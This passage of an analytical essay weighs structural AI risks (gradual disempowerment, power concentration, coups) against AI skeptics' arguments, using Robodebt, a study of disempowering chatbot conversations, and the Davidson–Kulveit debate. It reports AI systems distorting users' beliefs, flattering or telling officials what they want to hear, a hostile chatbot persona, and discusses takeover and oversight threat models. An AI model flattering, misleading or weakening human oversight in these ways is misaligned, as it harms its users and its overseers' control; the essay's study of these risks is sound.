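Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this process. A firm can run an AI system all night and avoid most of the rules that apply to employees. A firm that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose to competitors that don't. People may also stop learning a skill before AI can fully replace it. A student who expects machines to be translating contracts ten years from now has little reason to spend five years learning to do it well.

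States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they wanted productive workers and motivated armies. AI could supply the tax revenue, policing and administration instead. Elections might continue, but protest would lose much of its force if the state could predict it and no longer needed the protesters' cooperation.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a closely related argument the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries rich in oil or minerals. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need a productive population to pay taxes, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Forethought's report suggests that taxing AI companies could have the same effect. The comparison makes the mechanism easy to believe, but some oil-rich countries escape the curse. Norway was already a democracy when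 it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners are another problem for the argument, because most do little paid work, yet democratic governments are wary of cutting their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the soldiers, officials and taxpayers in these countries are still people, and that most hope to draw a pension one day.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that destroyed their followers tended to die out too. AI can now also produce, recommend and respond to culture, which could help ideas that are bad for people survive. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could then adopt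 the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so the case is only weak evidence that culture could spread without people.

When one of these systems goes wrong, it can influence the others that might have corrected it, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy may also create a new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces people's lost wages but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from harmful AI content gains power over what they read.

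Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes capable AI. In their paper's summary, they say disempowerment will come mainly from "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", including work, decision-making, art and companionship. They also say it can happen without any deliberate or even "agentic" action by AI.

These two statements are compatible only if "agentic" refers to a machine's goals. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to seek power, so LeCun and Zador's argument about dominance doesn't apply to it. But it does require a great many capable agents, because the work that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind includes making investments, choosing suppliers and running government departments. A machine can do this work well only if it can act competently for long periods with little help, which is the ability that Patel, Karpathy and Marcus doubt.

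### Could static models replace enough people?

The argument might still work if static models could replace most people with the help of regular retraining, written notes and a few human staff who take over when a model fails.

Retraining should work best for jobs that many people do in much the same way. If 50,000 people process insurance claims, a developer can collect millions of examples and spread the cost of retraining over many customers. Patel's video editor is a harder case because what that person learns in six months about one channel and its audience is worth little to anyone else, so no developer has much reason to train a model on it. Notes can record that a client dislikes phone calls, but they are a worse way to pass on a skill, as Patel's saxophone example suggests.

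That leaves people to handle whatever the model can't. Suppose an office of 100 clerks handles 1,000 claims a day, ten each, and a model then takes over 900 of them reliably. If the other 100 each take three times as long as the average claim did, the office needs 30 clerks. These numbers are invented, but they show that a system can be far from full automation and still remove most of the jobs, unless the number of claims grows a lot.

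The skeptic's best reply is that the remaining 30 people have more leverage than before. The office can't run without them, so they can ask for more money or stop all work by walking out. If something similar is true of hospitals, ministries and armies, then people as a group still matter, because they are still needed when things go wrong. On this view, human influence depends more on whether the work can continue without people than on how much of it they do.

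Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. They include a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete. The early rise supports the skeptic, but the later collapse suggests that people could lose their bargaining power while some of them are still needed. However, the model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time, which a paradigm skeptic denies. If that share stops falling at, say, a tenth, the model no longer implies that wages collapse.

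The reply is strong for the clerks who stay, but weaker for people in general. The 70 who lost their jobs have no leverage over the office, and some of them could replace anyone who walks out. When the 30 retire, their successors may be hard to train, because people usually learn to handle difficult cases by handling many easy ones first, and the machine now handles the easy ones. Experts might become scarce enough to dictate their terms, but then only a small profession would have influence.

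The reply is also weak when applied to governments. People restrain governments partly through what they do in ordinary cases. An official may quietly ignore a cruel rule, and a soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd. If people see only the cases the machine cannot handle, they will not see the ones it can, and a police system might have no technical difficulty listing everyone who attended a protest. People could therefore still be needed for exceptions but have no chance to refuse routine orders. A law requiring a person to approve every arrest would help, but that protection would come from the law and not from the limits of the technology.

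People who are free to overrule an AI may still be worse off if they do. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that rejects its AI's advice and then sees the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was better. This would be a serious problem if the AI were that good. But as long as AI remains unreliable in new situations, boards will often be right to overrule it, and they will have good reason to keep people who know when to do so.

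Cultural work rarely requires anyone to handle exceptions. A song or a chatbot's conversation doesn't have to be correct, and an AI companion that forgets things can use stored notes. If the skeptics are right to doubt AI's learning and reliability, those weaknesses protect people least in culture, more in the economy, and most in physical work.

Static models could probably cause some gradual disempowerment. If pay for work fell from 60 percent of a country's GDP to 40 percent, the country would still depend on its workers, but less than before. Static models seem much less able to cause the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear most, in which people permanently lose all meaningful influence, because that requires machines to replace people almost everywhere. Slow adoption alone wouldn't prevent this outcome, since their argument already allows for a slow process. A diffusion skeptic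 would have to show that adoption will stop well short of replacing people, or that societies will use the extra time to protect themselves.

The table shows how each skeptical claim would affect each argument if the claim were true and remained true.

| Skeptical claim | AI amplifies other dangers | A few own or control the best tools | AI-enabled coups | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
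| Static models can't learn on the job | Almost no effect | Limits how much work owners can automate | Makes power harder to keep than to seize | Defeats near-total replacement unless retraining makes up for it |
| Language models can't picture the world or plan | Almost no effect | Limits what the tools can do; surveillance survives | Defeats robot coups; step-by-step removal of checks survives | Defeats replacement in physical work and management, but not in culture |
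| AI is unreliable in unfamiliar cases | Doesn't defeat it, and may add accidents | Owners still need people to check the work | Makes a sudden coup very risky | People who handle exceptions keep some leverage |
| Intelligence brings no drive to dominate | No effect, except on the route through misaligned AGI | No effect | No effect, since people supply the ambition | No effect |
| Adoption is slow | Little effect, since many of the tools are already in use | Delays it | Delays coups that need widely deployed military AI | Delays it |

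## If the skeptics are right, is structural danger smaller or larger?

Most of the arguments about ordinary AI tools survive the skeptics' doubts, but what they describe could still be unlikely. How much anyone should worry also depends on how likely structural harm is if the skeptics are right, compared with if they are wrong. Here "right" means that for the next few decades AI stays useful and spreads widely, but still can't do most jobs without people. This goes further than paradigm skepticism, which Byrnes accepts while expecting a different method to produce superintelligence.

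### People are still needed, and they have time

The most direct reason to expect less danger is that limited AI leaves employers and governments dependent on people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But Narayanan points out in his slides that projections now show the profession growing for decades.

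A common explanation is that a job is a bundle of tasks, so AI can take over some of them while people do the rest. Narayanan doubts that this fully explains the growth in radiology, because that growth doesn't seem to come from any particular skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, people could keep their jobs, and the bargaining power that goes with them, even when AI does each task well. Radiology is a favourable case, though, because licensing and malpractice law protect doctors, and most translators have no such protection.

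Narayanan also predicts that most future work will be specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined almost all work. Employers would depend on these workers, but like the clerks who handle a model's exceptions, the workers would have influence only if they could refuse the work and were hard to replace.

The other reason for optimism is that society may have time to respond. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that this gives society "many points of leverage". A hospital can reject a product, a regulator can demand a trial and a court can stop a programme. They also want many of the limits on AI's power to lie outside the AI system, so that it can't remove them by improving its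 own design. And if adoption is slow, one city can see another's mistakes before buying the same software.

Their guide also gives some reasons to doubt that time will help this much. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and websites more numerous. Now a new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and people have to decide whether to use it while others tell them they will be left behind. The institutions that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to protect people from it. And in fiercely competitive fields such as law, according to the guide, better tools can escalate an arms race without doing society much good.

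### When AI is barely cheaper than people

The case for greater danger starts from the possibility that AI replaces people without being much better than they were. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the displacement effect in *Automation and New Tasks*. Automation also makes production cheaper, so output grows and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. New technology may also create tasks for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. They attribute slower employment growth over three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

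Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technology "so-so" when it is just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the people it replaces. Such technology displaces workers and brings them little of the growth that might make up for it.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in output roughly equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on them. Suppose wages are an economy's only cost and total $100 billion. AI takes over tasks that firms used to pay people $5 billion to do, or 5 percent of the total. If AI does them for $3 billion, it saves 40 percent, and output rises by about 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percent. If AI does them for $4.75 billion, it saves only 5 percent, and output rises by about 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. People lose $5 billion worth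 of work in both cases.

If pay for the remaining tasks grows in line with output, the total wage bill ends up at about $96.9 billion with the better AI and about $95.2 billion with the so-so AI. The so-so AI would also leave the government less to redistribute to displaced workers. Even if the government could tax away the whole gain and give it to them, this would replace 40 percent of their lost wages with the better AI and 5 percent with the so-so AI.

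The calculation leaves out what firms pay for buildings and machines. If wages were 60 percent of all costs, the gains in output would be only 1.2 and 0.15 percent. It also leaves out new tasks for people, which might eventually employ everyone who lost work. And it ignores quality, so a chatbot that saves a company money by giving customers worse answers counts as pure gain.

The most doubtful assumption here is that both kinds of AI displace the same number of people. A firm has a strong reason to reorganise an office to save 40 percent, but it may not bother to save 5 percent. So-so automation is also easier to undo. A firm that rehires its former workers, if they are still available, gives up only a small saving, and a country that restricts the technology gives up only a quarter of a percent of output. Weak AI is therefore worse for workers per job it takes, but it may take fewer jobs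 and be easier for society to reverse.

Competition could still make firms automate more than is good for them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose customers include one another's workers. Suppose there are ten such firms, again with invented numbers. A firm saves $30,000 by replacing one more worker, but the worker then spends less, which costs the ten firms $40,000 in total. The firm bears only a tenth of this loss, $4,000, so it replaces the worker even though the firms as a group end up $10,000 worse off.

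In the model, firms automate more than they would choose together, by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where ℓ is the demand lost when a worker is displaced, N is the number of firms, and k reflects how quickly further automation becomes more expensive. This excess doesn't depend on s, the saving from automation, so if AI saves less, firms automate less overall but the excess stays the same. That supports the worry about mediocre AI, but the formula assumes that s is greater than ℓ, so it doesn't cover AI that saves almost nothing.

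The result also reverses if displaced workers find better-paid jobs. They then spend more, but each firm gets only a fraction of the extra spending its automation creates, so firms automate too little. *The AI Layoff Trap* acknowledges that building data centres and energy infrastructure creates some such jobs, but argues that displaced workers are more likely to earn less, because they have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

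### What a crude tool did in Australia

Governments don't lose customers when they automate badly, so they may have even less reason to stop. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a far cruder tool than a language model to try to recover welfare benefits that the Department of Human Services had overpaid since 2010. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight, and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported.

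Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so they seemed to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. This is unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

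*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Information Age's higher figure of 526,000 people counts everyone who received a notice.

Robodebt is good evidence that a public authority will use a tool that works badly. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface to her report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A more capable system might have read people's payslips and raised far fewer false debts, but it would not have made officials respect the law more. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports the inquiry's finding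 that officials pressed ahead although they knew the scheme was unlawful.

The case also shows how hard it can be to work out afterwards who was responsible. The inquiry heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, but according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it had so little direct evidence of what happened that it had to rely heavily on emails, briefs and other documents. Cassandra Goldie, who heads the Australian Council of Social Service, complained in 2025 that the people who designed and authorised the scheme had still not been held to account. Automation may have contributed to this, since no official had to look at each case and decide that the person owed money, though large bureaucracies were also good at spreading blame before they had computers.

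Time didn't help as much as Narayanan and Kapoor might hope. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says oversight agencies held several inquiries during those years and a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging. People used the available points of leverage, but for about three years these weren't enough to stop the scheme.

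In the end, though, the government cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts. A further settlement in 2025 brought the total redress to about A$2.4 billion, much more than the A$1.7 billion the scheme was meant to recover. The scheme was a serious abuse of power, but it didn't give anyone lasting control over the state. The tool's unreliability may have helped to end the scheme, because so many people could see that their debts were wrong. A government that accurately found every small overpayment and pursued each one within the law might have met much less opposition.

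Australia has since had a similar dispute over care for old people. In November 2025 its government made an Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory for deciding how much support each person qualifies for. Human assessors collect the information but can't override the result. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were assigned a lower level of support, and that the department received 834 requests for internal review. By April 2026 the Ombudsman was investigating complaints. The Senate then passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed it by July.

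This response came faster than the one to Robodebt, so institutions may have learned something. But the assessors' position shows that people can lose influence over a system that still needs them. The tool depends on them to visit people and fill in forms, yet they have no say in the decision. Another Australian bill would let computer systems make judgements about disability support that have so far depended on human discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, says it would also make automated decisions harder to review.

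### What people hand over to a chatbot

Robodebt's victims knew something had gone wrong. Slow changes might provoke less resistance, particularly if people welcome them at the time. The best large-scale evidence about how present models affect their users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of their co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

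The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower someone in one of three ways. Claude might distort a person's view of reality, for example by confirming an imaginary government plot. It might make moral judgements for them, such as declaring a partner "toxic". Or it might take over an important personal action, as when someone sends a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a person really valued or did next.

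Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000 a day. Including moderate cases, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some disempowering potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

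Some transcripts showed that harm had probably happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018 percent, people had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values, such as sending messages Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot.

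The figures are also imprecise. Claude itself did the rating, and more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so an error of one level could turn a mild case into a moderate one.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowering potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Users who had acted against their own values gave lower ratings, probably because many of them realized they had done so. Conversations with disempowering potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kind of person who leaves feedback may have changed.

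This gives some support to the idea that people can fail to resist a harmful change. Sharma and colleagues suggest that "gradual habituation could obscure accumulating costs", as it may have done with social media. They didn't test this, and they couldn't have observed habituation because they examined each conversation separately instead of following people over time.

Findings about individuals are even harder to extend to institutions. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by whether someone sees their situation accurately and acts on their own values. A Robodebt victim who knew the debt was false and said so was not disempowered in this sense, but could still lose money because the department had power over them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much disempowerment of the kind they measured, and they leave its more structural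 forms to future research.

Individual effects also don't necessarily add up to a structural one. If thousands of people accept bad advice about their own relationships, it causes a lot of unhappiness but gives nobody more power over a parliament or a market. A chatbot that pushed most of its users in the same direction, as LeCun fears, would matter more politically, but the rates don't show whether this happened.

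AI use can also harm an institution without harming any individual user. Sharma and colleagues compare some losses of skill to forgetting how to navigate by the stars, which doesn't disempower a person who has satellite navigation. That is reasonable for one traveller, but if every official in a benefits office forgets how to check a claim by hand, no one there can tell when the software is wrong.

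Sharma and colleagues propose one way the individual effects could reach institutions. Before AI competes with people alone, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working without it. If the teams are more efficient but their work reflects people's values less well, they may win anyway, and important work would then gradually stop reflecting what people want. This could happen with static models that need constant help, so it fits the world the skeptics describe. But consumer conversations are a poor test of it, and the lowest rates were in technical work such as software development, where such teams are already common. A better test would compare the decisions of officials who have an AI assistant with those of officials who decide the same cases without one.

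### How the two cases combine

Invented probabilities can illustrate how much someone arguing for greater danger would have to show. Suppose that dangers that need AI to replace people widely, such as complete gradual disempowerment, have a 1 percent chance of happening if the skeptics are right and a 10 percent chance if they are wrong. Suppose also that dangers that need only tools, such as a government using surveillance to stay in power, have a 5 percent chance either way. For simplicity, assume that at most one of the two kinds of danger happens, so their chances can be added.

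The total is then 6 percent if the skeptics are right and 15 percent if they are wrong. Someone who is 50 percent confident that the skeptics are right should put it at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 15, or 10.5 percent. If their confidence rises to 90 percent, the total falls by about a third, to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 15, or 6.9 percent.

The example so far assumes that the tools are no more dangerous if AI is weak. If they are more dangerous, because governments rely on bad systems for longer or nobody can be held responsible for them, the 5 percent is too low for the case where the skeptics are right. At 14 percent, the total is 15 percent whether the skeptics are right or wrong, so skepticism is no longer reassuring. Above 14 percent, the total is higher if they are right, so skepticism is a reason to worry more.

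| Chance of dangers that need only tools, if the skeptics are right | Total at 50% confidence in the skeptics | Total at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 13% | 11.4% |
| 14% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 18% | 20.4% |

The totals treat the dangers as mutually exclusive. If they were independent and could both happen, the totals would fall by at most half a percentage point. This assumption would matter more if one danger led to the other. For example, a government with good surveillance could stop people from organising while AI replaced them at work.

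The threshold also depends on the other invented numbers. If the chance of the dangers that need wide substitution would rise only to 4 percent if the skeptics were wrong, weak AI would only need to raise the chance of the other dangers from 5 to 8 percent to cancel the reassurance. So a person who thinks full replacement is unlikely even with very capable AI should find skepticism less comforting than someone who fears full replacement.

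With the original numbers, weak AI would have to make the dangers from tools nearly three times as likely, and the evidence doesn't come close to showing this. Robodebt shows that a state can do great harm with bad software, but states can buy bad software whether or not better AI arrives later. The skeptics being right would add to the danger only if governments then depended on unreliable systems for longer or used them more carelessly. Marcus warns about a determined government using unreliable models, which is a plausible example of such carelessness, but nobody has measured how common it is.

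Better AI could also make the same tools more dangerous, for example by making surveillance more useful to a government. Suppose the dangers that need only tools have a 5 percent chance of occurring if the skeptics are right and an 8 percent chance if they are wrong. Raising confidence in the skeptics from 50 to 90 percent would then lower the total risk from 12 to 7.2 percent, a slightly bigger reduction than before.

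Structural danger is therefore probably smaller if the skeptics are right. But in the original example, 5 of the remaining 6.9 percentage points come from dangers that need only tools, and those 5 points would remain even if we were certain that the skeptics are right.

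## Are power concentration and disempowerment simply things people do with AI?

Most of the danger that remains if the skeptics are right comes from people using AI, and many skeptics therefore treat it as a separate kind of problem. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes to eight speakers the argument that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, that any harm therefore comes from human decisions, and that the danger to civilisation is human misuse, not autonomous AI. Seven speakers on the pessimistic side also feared human actors, and expected a few companies or states to use powerful AI to control whole populations. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this danger replaces the one from autonomous systems or adds to it.

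Calling a danger human-driven can mean that someone intends the harm, that people's choices cause it, or that people could stop it. A burglary is human-driven in all three senses. People cause a traffic jam by choosing to drive, but nobody wants it. No single driver can end it by going home, but the city might with a toll, if voters accept one.

Gradual disempowerment is more like the traffic jam. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen without anyone intending it. They accept that people's choices cause it, at least early on, since managers, officials and customers each pick the AI because it does the job better or more cheaply. But they question whether people could stop it. One firm usually can't, because a rival would take its place. All the firms and governments together could, but only if they agree while they can still enforce the agreement. Power concentration is a more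 mixed case, since it can come from a planned coup or from a monopoly that nobody may have planned.

### A danger without a villain

In his June 2026 essay *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick argues that AI could gradually destroy liberal democracy by working as intended. Butterick is a designer, programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI companies, so he is not neutral. He borrows the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea that some technologies favour a certain distribution of power, whatever their makers intended.

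Winner's example is a mechanical tomato harvester from the 1950s. It was very productive, but only growers with plenty of capital could afford one, and the others couldn't compete. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. This happened without any fault in the machine or any plot against small farmers.

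Butterick expects AI to do something similar to workers in general. Employers have a reason to cut staff before their competitors do, and investors may reward them before the AI is shown to work. He cites a technology company that laid off 40 percent of its employees in early 2026 and attributed the decision to AI. Its shares rose by nearly 25 percent. People without wages would then depend on AI companies for cheap or free goods and services, perhaps including healthcare. The US government can't withdraw someone's unemployment benefit for criticising it, because the constitution protects free speech, but a private company could cut off a critic. The government would also be poorer, since income and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of its revenue in 2023. In a dispute between the government and an AI company, many citizens might side with the company because they depended on it.

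Concentrated influence doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly expects anyone who predicts the latter to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Butterick partly explains this, since people who depend on a company may be reluctant to vote against it. He is less convincing on why companies, rather than governments, would distribute the goods. He finds it "inconceivable" that American AI companies would consent to high taxes, but governments don't usually need taxpayers' consent.

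He also compares the process to a river carving the Grand Canyon, which goes too far because people made choices. Growers chose to buy harvesters, and Winner himself stressed the early decisions about whether to develop a technology and how to design it. Butterick's main example of a democracy that lost its freedoms, Venezuela, also involves someone who deliberately took power. The country was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, then used oil money to win support, ended term limits and took control of the courts. So the erosion may begin without anyone malign but need somebody to take advantage of it later. That need offers little reassurance, because somebody usually wants power when it becomes easy to take.

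### Davidson's case that somebody still wins

Butterick's story leaves AI companies in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues think the process could continue until no people are in charge. Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, doubts this last step in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He grants that AI may do nearly all the work, but he thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power.

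Davidson first argues that if nobody pays AI systems, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If somebody does pay them, their wages may fall to the cost of the computing they run on, because it is easy to make more of them, and they could then save very little. If they earned more than that, governments could tax most of it and give it to people. Davidson also sees no competitive pressure to let AI own anything, because an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, leave it entirely unsupervised and still keep the profit.

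Davidson's argument about culture depends on his argument about income. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money decide what sells. He expects people who consume harmful material to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing.

Davidson agrees that a government which no longer needs its citizens' work may neglect them. But he argues that presidents and company heads would keep their formal powers, and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, if researchers had solved alignment. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI laboratories would let themselves lose it. Only a few dozen people would have to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly.

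Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two leaders decide each year whether to hold back or to race ahead by handing more control to AI. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A leader who races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. In a single year, racing scores higher whatever the other leader does. But suppose each leader holds back until the other races, then races every year after that, and there is always a 50 percent chance of another year. Holding back is then worth 6 points on average, and racing is worth 5. If the chance of another year is 25 percent, holding back is worth 4 points and racing about 4.3, so cooperation breaks down. Davidson's hope therefore depends on nobody being able to win permanently in one round, and on each leader being able to see what the other has done.

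Davidson also thinks gradual disempowerment would give people time to respond. They may notice a coup or an AI takeover too late, but disempowerment would unfold over years, during which millions of AI systems could work on alignment. He also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, since well-aligned AI might govern better than selfish and closed-minded people do.

Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. But he grants that markets can concentrate power without anyone seizing it. Owners and officials might let competition run its course, which would leave nearly everyone else without influence. This is close to Butterick's argument, and Davidson finds it much more convincing than the claim that everyone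 loses power.

### What the replies answer

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment. If it means that AI does what humanity would want on reflection, he accepts Davidson's claim. Davidson answered that even under the weaker definition he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so their disagreement isn't only about the definition.

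On income, Kulveit pointed out that owners rely on the state to protect their property. Davidson asked how this differed from the present. Someone answered on Kulveit's behalf that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. David Duvenaud, another co-author, told 80,000 Hours that owners might end up like the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also observed that ordinary people had no direct way to invest in private companies such as Anthropic and xAI, though nobody had set out to exclude them.

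These are good reasons for ordinary owners to worry, but in both of Duvenaud's examples the wealth went to other people. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would fail to keep even a small share forever.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about companies that AI systems would run for human owners, suggests why an owner might share wealth with an AI. If the company did well, the owner might benefit from paying the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. That would answer Davidson's point about competition only if the AI had goals its owner didn't share, which would again be misalignment.

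Kulveit's reply on culture is stronger. Rich people can demand whatever they want, but culture shapes their wants, and a billionaire can pick up ideas from anonymous social media accounts whose owners have hardly any money. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. The person answering for Kulveit pointed out that this wouldn't help much if the owners were shareholders in companies competing to produce the most irresistible clickbait.

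Kulveit also doubts that formal power will remain real power. British officials do many things in the king's name without giving him much say. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the institution, with its leaders approving whatever the AI proposes. The alternative is AI that serves a president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. This is a real dilemma, but a dictator would be one of Davidson's few winners. Davidson also asks why, if the AI served the institution, the institution's leaders wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals.

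The history of kings is also awkward for Kulveit. Another reader objected that English kings didn't lose power through a subtle process. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament, which the reader thought looked more like the traditional picture of an AI takeover.

Davidson's claim that a few leaders can coordinate is easier to attack. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that a leader might happily accept a hundred years of wealth and power and let AI take over afterwards. Every leader who made this bargain would put pressure on the others to do the same, because those who refused might not keep up. Leaders would also have to divide the gains from cooperation, and there is no obviously correct way to do that. When Davidson tried to argue the other side, he added that two countries may want to check that each other's AI will keep a promise, but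 neither will let the other's AI inspect its systems, for fear of giving away secrets.

Good advice may not solve this. Duvenaud points to wars that nobody could prevent even though everyone saw them coming. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes monkeys in a valuable forest next to a city, some with human representatives who sincerely plead their case. The representatives can see that other humans are putting the city's growth first, but they can't stop it. Ordinary people might not have advisers that loyal. Duvenaud expects governments to keep fully obedient AI for themselves and allow everyone else only versions that won't help organise an effective protest.

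The replies make it doubtful that leaders would reliably stop a process they disliked. They are much weaker evidence that the leaders themselves would end up powerless, and in the co-author's example the leaders stay powerful for a century. Davidson is probably right that a few people winning is the more likely result, though his factor of ten is only a guess.

### What this leaves for the skeptic

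| Danger | Does someone intend it? | Do people's choices cause it? | Could people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coup with obedient AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they discover the plot in time |
| Markets concentrate power | Not necessarily | Yes | Governments could, while they still depend on voters |
| Everyone loses influence | No | Yes, at least early on | Davidson thinks leaders could; his critics doubt that they would manage it |

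If Davidson is right, a skeptic who denies that AI will be misaligned can largely set aside the last row of the table but not the other two. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if aligned AI were powerful enough to dominate humanity, the people who controlled it could use it to do so, and if several people had access, any of them might try to subjugate the rest. A paradigm skeptic may doubt that AI will become that powerful, but weaker tools already help employers and governments.

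Most skeptics' arguments aren't enough to set aside the last row either. The version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson finds most distinctive involves AI that doesn't seek power but isn't fully truthful and doesn't quite serve its users' interests. LeCun and Zador's argument about evolution doesn't rule this out, and Marcus's complaint that language models make things up is a reason to expect it. A chatbot that tells a minister what she wants to hear isn't the truthful adviser Davidson expects leaders to consult, even though it isn't a rogue agent. But AI that unreliable would leave people with a lot of the work, while Davidson and his critics are mostly discussing a world in which people have hardly any.

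If his critics are right, people's choices would still cause the harm, but no person or small group could end it by changing their minds. The label "human-driven" would be accurate about the cause, but it would wrongly suggest that someone is in control. Someone who takes it to mean misuse will look for a culprit and, after finding none, may conclude that there is no danger.

### Restraining people or changing their incentives

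When someone intends the harm, it makes sense to restrain that person. Auditors can search a model for hidden loyalties, a law can require military robots to refuse illegal orders, and a court can punish plotters. These measures wouldn't have helped the small tomato growers, because punishing one farmer for buying a harvester would have left every other farmer with the same reason to buy one.

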